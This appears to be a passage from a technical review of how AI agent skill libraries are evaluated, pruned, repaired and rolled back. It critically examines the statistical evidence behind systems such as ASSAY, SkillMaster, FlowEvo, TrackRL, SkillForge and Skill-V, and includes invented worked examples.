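The measurements are too noisy to support that figure. Each estimate compares about five runs with about seven, so its standard deviation can be as high as 0.29. If a skill had no effect and each of 15 tasks succeeded half the time, the skill's range would typically be about 1.0. The payment skill, an example chosen from 103, had a range of 1.17. Wang and colleagues' own simulation shows that almost every skill would exceed a range of 0.40 by chance. It also shows that 12 sets have only a 38.5% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30 on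 one task. Fifty sets would raise this to 98%.

Another problem is that every task uses the same 12 sets. With 103 skills, about two pairs can be expected to appear in exactly the same sets, so the two skills in each pair would get identical scores on every task, even if one was helpful and the other harmful.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weak for single skills and offer six other pieces of evidence. Some of these would look much the same if the scores were noise. For example, the skills that ASSAY hides have lower scores than those it keeps, but ASSAY uses those scores to choose which skills to hide. Hiding the highest-scoring skills instead was a more useful check, and it lowered performance by 4.7 points.

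The paper doesn't make clear whether this fall is relative to normal masking or to no masking. If it is relative to normal masking on the 168 tasks in the ablation below, the reversed version would still have scored about 73%, compared with 69.9% without masking. Part of the benefit could then come from hiding some skills, regardless of which ones.

### Choosing skills for each task

ASSAY first uses the estimates to reorganise the library. It has a model split each skill with a large range into two versions, each with its own condition. For example, one skill was an instruction to go through every page of a list. After the split, one version applied this instruction when the agent was comparing products, and the other ruled it out when the agent already knew which item to buy. ASSAY then retires skills with little average effect and merges near-duplicates.

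A split has to do at least as well as the original skill on the 15 development tasks, but these tasks are not an independent acceptance set because results on them prompted the split. The retirement rule is also odd because it removes any skill whose mean effect is between −0.10 and +0.10 but keeps one with a mean effect of −0.20. It would remove the payment skill unless the system splits it first.

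For each new task, ASSAY then decides which skills to hide:

1. It finds the eight development tasks whose instructions are most similar to the new one.
2. For each skill, it averages the estimated effects on those eight tasks, giving more weight to closer matches.
3. It hides skills with an average below −0.10, except for a protected group.
4. If fewer than 30 skills would remain, it uses the whole library.

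Searching for relevant skills wouldn't achieve the same thing, because a harmful skill can be relevant. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule about checking a list before working through it. The rule resembles a task that looks up a single record, but it makes the agent do unnecessary checks on that task.

The ablation adds one component at a time for GPT-5.1 on 168 AppWorld tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed | Change (points) |
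|---|---|---|
| No skills | 61.9% | – |
| With five hand-written templates | 67.9% | +6.0 |
| With the library reorganised | 69.9% | +2.0 |
| With skills chosen for each task | 77.4% | +7.5 |

Choosing skills for each task contributed the most. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is which skills the agent sees on a given task, not which skills the library contains.

This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only moderately. The last step adds about 13 tasks, and the paper reports no repeated runs for it. The table also has no row for adding the learned library itself. The original library from ACE, the method that supplied the skills, scored 67.3% without any of these changes, so the 6 points credited to the templates may include the library's effect.

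The results are also mixed when tasks are grouped by how closely they match the development tasks. If the estimates carry over to similar tasks, the closest matches should benefit most. Compared with no skills, the full system gained 4.8 points on the quarter of tasks with the poorest matches, 19.0 and 16.7 on the middle two quarters, and 7.1 on the quarter with the best. Each quarter has only 42 tasks, so chance may explain part of this pattern.

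The evidence for ASSAY as a whole is stronger. All seven models completed more AppWorld tasks with it than without skills, on both an easier and a harder test set. On the harder set of 417 tasks, GPT-5.1's success rate was 52.5% without skills, 49.9% with ACE's library and 66.4% with ASSAY. However, 66.4% is lower than the published rates for all three difficulty levels (88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3%), which is impossible for an average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

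On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, five of the seven models improved. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same with and without the system.

### The same comparison for edits and live use

Three other systems compare runs with and without a change, but what they leave out differs:

| Method | What it compares | Tasks per decision |
|---|---|---|
| SkillBrew | Retrieved skills with and without one of them | Every training task that retrieved the skill |
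| ASSAY | Random sets with and without a skill | 15 |
| SkillMaster | Library before and after one edit | 4 |
| Skill-α | One skill before and after one edit | 1 |
| FlowEvo | Episodes that use a skill and episodes that withhold it | Different tasks in each group |

Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLMASTER*, train a model to manage its own library. After every task, the model adds a skill, revises one or leaves the library unchanged. The training system then runs four related tasks with the old library and with the edited one. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores between 1 and 2, with more points for using fewer steps:

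score = 1 + (step limit − steps used) / step limit

The reward for the edit is the average change in score plus a bonus for consistency:

reward = average change + 0.3 × (tasks with a higher score − tasks with a lower score) / 4

During training, the library keeps an edit only if this reward is positive. That rule can admit a regression. Suppose the step limit is 50 and the agent completes all four tasks in 40 steps each with the old library, scoring 1.2 on each. With the edit, it completes three of them in 25 steps each, scoring 1.5 on each, and fails the fourth. The average change in score is (3 × 0.3 − 1.2) / 4 = −0.075, but the bonus is 0.3 × (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.15. The reward is +0.075, so the library keeps the edit even though it broke one of the four tasks.

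The model can't delete skills, so the comparison tests new edits rather than old entries. After training, the system saves every valid edit without running the comparison. The trained model completed 98.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 89.9% and 72.7% for the strongest competitor. These scores reflect the whole training method, so they don't show how well the reward identifies harmful edits.

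*Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller comparison to train Skill-α, a model that writes skills from documents or records of earlier attempts. The model builds a single skill through a series of edits, which can add, revise, merge or delete passages. In training, it proposes eight actions at each step. Another agent attempts one task with the old version of the skill and with each edited version. An edit earns a reward of 1 if it improves the result and 0 otherwise. Leaving the skill unchanged earns 1 only if none of the other proposals improves the result.

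On two of the three training benchmarks, the test task comes from attempts that failed or only partly succeeded. The reward can therefore show whether an edit fixes a failure, but not whether it breaks a task the agent had fully solved. An edit that makes things worse also gets a reward of 0, the same as one that changes nothing.

Luck makes it harder for the model to learn when to leave a skill alone. Suppose the agent fails the task with the old skill but has a 20% chance of passing with each of seven useless edits. It will pass with at least one of them 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷), and when it does, the model gets no reward for correctly deciding to change nothing.

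Even so, the finished skills outperformed those of the strongest competing method by 3.1 points on one benchmark and 6.7 on another. This is evidence that noisy comparisons can be useful for training when the model sees many of them, but not that a single one is enough to admit an edit.

### Withholding a skill during normal work

*FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's successful attempts into skills, which are small programs that the agent can run again or use as guidance. To avoid extra test runs, the system occasionally withholds a skill during the agent's ordinary tasks. It then compares the success rates of matched episodes with and without the skill. If the rate with the skill stays more than 10 percentage points lower, the system stops using the skill but keeps a copy for diagnosis.

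The two groups contain different tasks, so one may be harder than the other. They can also be very small. In one run on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 2 of 14 episodes with a skill for placing two objects, and in 1 of 3 without it. The difference was −19 points, and the system suppressed the skill.

If the skill had no effect, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one of the three successes fell among the three episodes without it. If the one successful episode without the skill had failed, the success rate would have been higher with the skill than without it. The decision may have been right, since 2 successes in 14 attempts is a poor record, but the comparison provides almost no evidence of harm. Another skill, for examining objects under a lamp, succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts, but it was never withheld in that run, so the system had no baseline for comparison.

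Ren and colleagues report that the full set of maintenance rules raised ALFWorld success from 80.6% to 85.6% over three runs. To test whether mistakes in judging success would undermine the system, they reversed 20% of the pass and fail labels in the admission step. Success fell from 85.6% to 83.8%, which was not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.227). They argue that the later comparison catches bad skills that the wrong labels let in.

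The test doesn't establish this. Dropping the requirement that an attempt succeed before it becomes a skill lowered the score by only 1.5 points, so the admission labels had little influence. The test also doesn't isolate what the withheld episodes contributed.

Wrong labels would matter more in the removal comparison. If a fifth of the results are reversed at random, a true success rate *p* appears as 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so every difference between success rates shrinks to 60% of its real size. A skill that lowers the success rate by 15 points would seem to lower it by only 9, too little to cross FlowEvo's threshold.

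### Limits of removal tests

The result of removing a skill applies only to the library, model and harness tested, so Wang and colleagues repeat the measurements for every model. In SkillBrew's transfer tests, GPT-4o completed 88.1% of ALFWorld tasks with the library from its own runs and 78.4% with the one from Qwen3-4B's runs. Qwen3-4B completed 60.4% with its own library and 53.7% with GPT-4o's. Each model still did much better with the other's library than with no skills (46.4% for GPT-4o and 38.8% for Qwen3-4B), which suggests that many of the skills were useful to both. But a decision to keep or delete a skill for one model may not be right for the other.

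Adding a skill can also make older removal results obsolete. If the library contains A but not B from the earlier example, removing A has a large effect. Once B is added, removing A has no effect, even though A's text hasn't changed. ASSAY assumes a fixed library, and Wang and colleagues leave updating its estimates to future work.

To measure a skill's total effect, the evaluator has to remove both its description and its body. ASSAY omits the entire text of a skill, and SkillBrew omits the whole of a retrieved skill. In Anthropic's format, an evaluator could easily hide only the body and leave the description in the context, but that test would miss any effect of the description itself (see "Paired runs with and without skills").

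Taking out a skill also shortens the context, so Huang's control, an irrelevant text of the same length, would be useful here too.

Finally, a removal experiment can measure a skill's value only on tasks that call for it. A procedure for closing the annual accounts will look useless in a test on tasks from March, and an operator who deletes it may not notice the loss until December. A zero effect can also mean that the model no longer needs the skill (see "Records of libraries after admission: retirement, repair and rollback"). To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to check whether any test tasks called for the skill.

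## Records of libraries after admission: retirement, repair and rollback

An admission gate tests a skill with one model, one set of tools, one mix of tasks and the skills already in the library. Any of these can change later while the skill's text stays the same. A newer model may no longer need the skill's advice, a tool's developer may rename a command the skill relies on, users may bring tasks that the acceptance set did not cover, and a skill added later may contradict the earlier one. An operator therefore has to keep testing skills after admission and be able to retire them, repair them or roll them back.

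### How a model update changes a skill's effect

In *Before the Next Rollout*, Wang, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured how the usefulness of unchanged skills shifts when the model changes. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

For each skill, they went back to the points in recorded attempts where the agent had first used it. From each point, the model before the update and the model after it both continued the task 16 times with the skill and 16 times with a control that left out the skill's specific advice. This gives two measures:

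- usefulness = success rate with the skill − success rate with the control
- shift = usefulness after the update − usefulness before it

A negative shift can occur without a regression. Suppose an update raises the success rate from 60% to 70% with a skill and from 40% to 65% without it. The skill's benefit falls from 20 points to 5, but the skill still helps, and the agent does better with or without it.

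Of the 47 skills with results from at least two tasks, 17 became less useful and 19 more useful, counting only shifts whose 95% interval excluded zero. If the updates had no effect, we would expect only two or three such shifts by chance. The intervals may be too narrow for skills with very few tasks, but that is unlikely to explain so large an excess. Each update was only five rounds of training for one small model, so these figures don't predict how many skills would become more or less useful with a new model release.

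Retesting every skill after every update takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that needs less. They calculated how the update had changed the model's next-word probabilities at previously recorded steps, with and without the skill. They then scored each skill by whether its influence had moved towards or away from rewarded behaviour. On average, two thirds of the five skills ranked as most suspect had become less useful, compared with 42% of all the skills evaluated. The method needs both versions of the model and the rewards from training, which an operator who rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

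Using the score to choose which skills to revise also improved the agent. Success on familiar ALFWorld tasks was 81.4%, compared with 72.1% when the system chose skills at random and 76.4% when it chose those with the most failures. The gate for these revisions was lenient and accepted any candidate unless it lowered the validation score by more than 5 points.

### Three skills with different fates

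TrackRL, the system in Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a record of each skill while it trains the agent. The agent attempts every training task eight times. In most of these attempts, the system decides at random whether to provide each selected skill or withhold it, so it can compare the two cases without extra runs. It tracks two quantities:

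- **Utility** is the success rate with the skill minus the success rate when the system withholds it.
- **Mastery** is the success rate when the system withholds the skill, calculated as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2).

Older results gradually lose weight, by half about every 34 training steps, because they describe an earlier version of the model. After at least ten comparisons, TrackRL can remove a skill in three ways:

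- It removes the skill as harmful if its utility is negative by more than two standard errors.
- It retires the skill as mastered if its utility is zero or less and its mastery, minus two standard errors, is at least 50% and at least the success rate on the same type of task without such skills. This rule applies only to advice about whole tasks, not single steps.
- If the library is over its limit, it removes skills with zero or negative utility, lowest first.

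Zhu and colleagues published three histories from a run of 160 steps:

| Type of advice | Record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Utility fell to −0.11 | Remove as harmful at step 91 |
| Whole tasks | Utility stayed at zero, mastery rose from 0.50 to 0.97 | Retire as mastered at step 39 |
| Single steps | Utility was 0.07 after 310 comparisons, with an interval above zero | Keep to the end |

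The second history doesn't show that the model learned the skill during training. Every skill's mastery score starts at 0.50, before any results. Ignoring that results lose weight over time, 32 successes in a row would raise the score to 33/34, or 0.97, even if the model could do the tasks from the start. The agent also still had other skills in many of these attempts. If one of them gave the same advice, the successes might have come from that skill rather than from what the model had learned, and removing it later could cause a regression.

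TrackRL applies its rule for harmful skills to hundreds of skills after every training step, so it will remove some harmless ones by chance. It also permanently blocks each removed skill and close copies of it, which is risky if a later model could use the advice.

Zhu and colleagues tested a version that never removes skills. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, success with skills fell from 78.1% to 71.9%, and success without them fell from 72.7% to 53.1%. An agent trained with a permanent library seems to depend on it more, which would make a later deletion more damaging. Because the test switches off all three kinds of removal together, and the size limit accounted for most removals, it doesn't show whether the rules for removing harmful or mastered skills work on their own.

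### Retiring and rewriting under a cap

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, use a simpler score, the success rate of all attempts that loaded the skill. Every ten training steps, their system updates the library:

1. It retires up to three skills with a success rate below 40%, after at least 20 uses, or 50 for skills from the original library.
2. It marks skills as stable if they reach 70% after at least 30 uses. They can't be retired unless their rate later falls below 50%.
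3. It chooses up to five skills between 40% and 70%, and a stronger model writes a new version of each from recent failures. The old version stays in the library.
4. If the library exceeds its cap of 85 to 100 skills, the system removes the weakest ones that are neither stable nor new.

Two people assigned a cause to each of the 318 retirements in the published records. Their first labels agreed only moderately, and they settled the differences by discussion. They attributed 237 retirements to a rigid order of steps. One ALFWorld skill, for example, had the agent pick up an object before going to any furniture, which failed when the agent had to find a lamp first. Only 10 retirements involved advice that the model no longer needed.

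Ge and colleagues' system retired 84 skills in the three main training runs, and 83 of them were versions it had written itself. These counts suggest that retirement mostly removed unsuccessful rewrites. Ge and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that useful skills become misleading as the model improves, and emphasise that 57% of the retired skills had once been stable. One unsuccessful rewrite included an instruction to click a "Description" tab that doesn't exist in WebShop. An admission gate might have caught that error, but new versions enter this library without a test and stay for at least 20 uses unless the cap removes them.

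The score also doesn't measure how the agent would do without the skill, the same flaw as in Library Drift's retirement rule. Ge and colleagues report that leave-one-out comparisons agreed with 93% of the retirement decisions, which is some reassurance for these benchmarks.

Without retirement and the cap, success fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, from 78.4% to 75.9% on WebShop and from 48.7% to 47.9% on search questions. Each version was trained only once, and the ALFWorld difference is about one task in 130, so the benefit is uncertain.

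### Mastered skills and skills that never worked

A skill that makes no difference may contain advice the model has already mastered, or it may never have worked. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang and colleagues argue that an operator should retire the first kind and repair the second. They retire a skill only if the model scores at least 0.8 out of 1 without it. A high score could also mean that the test was easy, so they also require the skill to raise another model's score on the same task by more than 0.1.

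They compared this rule with ASSAY's, which retires a skill if its average effect is between −0.10 and +0.10. A model wrote a test task for each skill in a large sample of public skills, and 844 passed the check with other models. For Qwen3.6-27B, 271 skills counted as mastered because the model scored at least 0.7 with and without them. Another 73 counted as not working because both scores were below 0.4.

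| Rule | Mastered skills retired | Non-working skills retired |
|---|---|---|
| Effect near zero | 166 of 271 | 42 of 73 |
| Unaided score of at least 0.8 | 209 of 271 | 0 of 73 |

The zero is guaranteed, because a skill with an unaided score of 0.8 can't belong to the group with scores below 0.4. In a fairer test, Wang and colleagues used one task to apply the rule and another to classify the skill. The unaided-score rule then retired 14% of the non-working skills and ASSAY's rule retired 45%, in a sample of 29 decisions. ASSAY's share fell to 7% when its rule also required the model to score at least 0.7 with the skill. The important change is to consider the model's score, either with or without the skill, as well as the difference between the two.

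Deleting a skill that doesn't work does no immediate harm, but then nobody repairs it and the agent still can't do the task. This may be why a deletion test on SkillsBench found no difference between the rules. Deleting the 18 skills chosen by the unaided-score rule raised the average score by 0.2 points, with an interval from a 2.4-point loss to a 2.7-point gain. Deleting the 31 chosen by the rule based on effect lowered it by 0.6 points, also well within chance. Deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points, so the benchmark could detect a large loss.

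A verdict from one task is not very reliable. Repeated measurements on the same task had a reliability of 0.90, but this fell to 0.41 when the evaluator used a different task for the same skill. Wang and colleagues estimate that three runs of one task misclassify 16% of skills, compared with 11% for one run on each of three tasks.

The verdict on a skill also depends on the model. Between any two of the four models tested, the verdicts differed for 14 to 23% of the skills. Of the skills that a rule retired for one model, 19 to 32% still worked for another. An operator who changes models should therefore repeat the test and be able to restore retired skills.

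The rules can disagree even with perfect measurements. This table uses invented pass rates and assumes that each skill meets the rules' additional conditions:

| Pass rate without → with the skill | SkillForge | Effect near zero | Unaided score | TrackRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% → 95% | Keep | Retire | Retire | Retire |
| 5% → 5% | Retire | Retire | Keep for repair | Keep until the library is full |
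| 10% → 35% | Retire | Keep | Keep for repair | Keep |
| 90% → 70% | Keep | Keep | Retire | Remove |

SkillForge's rule makes the worst mistakes here, in the last two rows.

### Repairing a skill by narrowing it

Many harmful skills give advice that is right in some situations, so an operator can often narrow the skill instead of deleting it. *SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving each skill a contract with a version number. The contract states the skill's purpose, its procedure, when it applies and what an observer should see if the agent follows it. These observable criteria can include required steps, forbidden actions and conditions for stopping.

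The system checks every attempt against the contracts that apply to the task. An attempt violates them if it meets too small a share of the weighted criteria, or if it breaks any criterion marked as mandatory. A violation alone doesn't mean that a contract is wrong. Skill-V looks for mismatches with the result:

| | Task succeeds | Task fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt meets the contracts** | Agreement | A contract may be too loose |
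| **Attempt violates the contracts** | A contract may be too strict | Agreement |

After a mismatch, a language model proposes a revision. The system then applies the old and new criteria to stored attempts and compares how well each set predicts success. The new criteria must not mispredict the outcome more often than the old ones, reject a larger share of successful attempts or have lower balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected). They must also preserve the skill's basic purpose, and a change to a mandatory criterion must improve at least one of the three measures.

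Suppose a spreadsheet skill has a criterion that the agent must convert dates before sorting. Of 20 stored attempts, 12 succeeded. The criterion wrongly rejects 5 of these, where the dates needed no conversion, and wrongly accepts 2 of the 8 failures. A revised criterion requires conversion only if the dates are stored as text. It rejects 1 success and accepts the same 2 failures. Mismatches fall from 7 to 3 and balanced accuracy rises from 67% to 83%, so the revision passes.

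This check tests whether the criteria describe old attempts better. The agent made those attempts with earlier versions of the skill, so the check doesn't test how it behaves with the revised one. A revision can also change the procedure, and a harmful new instruction could pass if the criteria still fit the old records. New skills get even less scrutiny, because Skill-V adds them after failures and makes them available immediately, before they have any criteria to test.

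Ma and colleagues report that their full system succeeds on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 85.9% of WebShop tasks, with a smaller library than methods that mainly add skills. The system also trains the agent and filters out skills that a model confidently judges irrelevant to the task, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the contract revisions. Ma and colleagues also find that revisions do no harm on earlier evidence, but this is partly because the acceptance rule rejects any revision that predicts those earlier results less well.

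### How to roll back a harmful edit

If an operator discovers a loss only after several more edits, rollback takes five steps:

1. **Record every version.** Save the whole library, the edit and the reason for it, the test results, and the versions of the model and harness. List any skills that the edit relies on.
2. **Detect the loss.** Regularly repeat tasks that older versions passed, including tasks outside the acceptance set.
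3. **Find the edit.** Test a version halfway between the last good one and the current one, then continue in the half where the loss appeared.
4. **Restore the lost behaviour.** Return to an earlier version, or remove or repair the responsible skill.
5. **Retest.** Run the lost tasks, the tasks that later edits fixed and a sample of others.

Repeatedly halving the range of edits takes about ten tests to find one bad edit among 1,000, but a chance pass or failure can send the search the wrong way. If an edit lowers a task's pass rate from 90% to 30%, a single run misses the damage 30% of the time. Taking the majority of five runs lowers that risk to 16%. The method also assumes that a single edit caused the loss and that no later edit repaired it.

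All of these tests should use the current model and harness. If the last good version of the library now fails too, the cause is probably outside the library, and restoring that version won't help.

In an invented case with 100 tasks, version 10 of a library passes 60. Version 11 adds a skill that converts all amounts to US dollars, which fixes 3 tasks and breaks 8 that need the original currency. The acceptance set contains none of those 8. Version 12 fixes 6 more tasks with a skill for reading tables. Version 13 fixes 5 with a skill for quarterly reports, which takes its figures from the converted amounts. Version 14 fixes 2 with a better description of a chart skill.

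The operator notices the currency errors at version 14, which passes 68 tasks. The average has risen by 8 points since version 10 despite the 8 regressions. Assuming that the edits have no other effects on each other, these are the options:

| Response | Tasks passed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Restore version 10 | 60 | The 8 lost tasks return, but three later edits disappear |
| Delete only the currency skill | 68 | The 8 tasks return, but its 3 gains and the 5 report tasks fail |
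| Delete it and rewrite the report skill | 73 | Only the currency skill's 3 gains disappear |
| Limit it to tasks that need dollars | 76 | All the later gains remain |

The second option exchanges one set of failures for another, so the total doesn't change. A record of each skill's inputs and outputs, like the one *SkillOps* keeps, could show the operator that the report skill needs the converted amounts, but it wouldn't reveal every dependency. For example, a later skill may contain a workaround for the currency error and cause a new error once that error is gone.

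The operator also has to recheck edits that seem unrelated, because the gates tested them with the currency skill in the library. If the skill writer learned from attempts made in that period, it may have copied the faulty advice into other skills. Restoring the library doesn't correct spreadsheets the agent has already changed or reverse payments it has already sent.

TrackRL, SkillForge and Skill-V include parts of this procedure, but their published experiments don't establish how well it works. Skill-V saves numbered versions, but its update rule can only accept a revision or keep the current version, not restore an earlier one. TrackRL can create a retired skill again if the agent starts failing, which is slower than restoring a saved copy. Hwang and colleagues' system reverts clearly harmful team changes before later edits can build on them, so it avoids the hardest part, which is undoing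 a change that later edits depend on.

A direct test would add a known harmful skill, let the library grow for several versions and then compare the four responses in the table. It should measure how long detection takes, how many of the broken tasks work again and how many later improvements are lost.

### Advice for libraries in use

According to Wang and colleagues, *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) recommends deleting a skill if the agent completes the task with or without it and gains almost nothing from it. Requiring both conditions avoids confusing a mastered skill with one that never worked. Wang and colleagues also note that maintainers already remove content that looks redundant on benchmarks, and that SkillsVote, a system for managing skills from collection to later revision, doesn't remove skills.

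*Agentic Continuous Evaluation of Skills* (2026) argues for judging skills by the difference they make, because a raw score also depends on how strong the agent is and how lenient the judge is. According to Wang and colleagues, it reports 171 cases with no overall difference, but doesn't separate tasks that passed both ways from tasks that failed both ways. An operator couldn't use that count to decide how many skills to retire and how many to repair.

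The results for TrackRL, SkillForge, Skill-V and the rules in *Beyond Gain* all come from benchmarks. They don't show how often a deployed library breaks something users relied on, how long the failure goes unnoticed, or how often a rollback repairs it without causing another failure. That evidence would have to come from libraries that people use over months.
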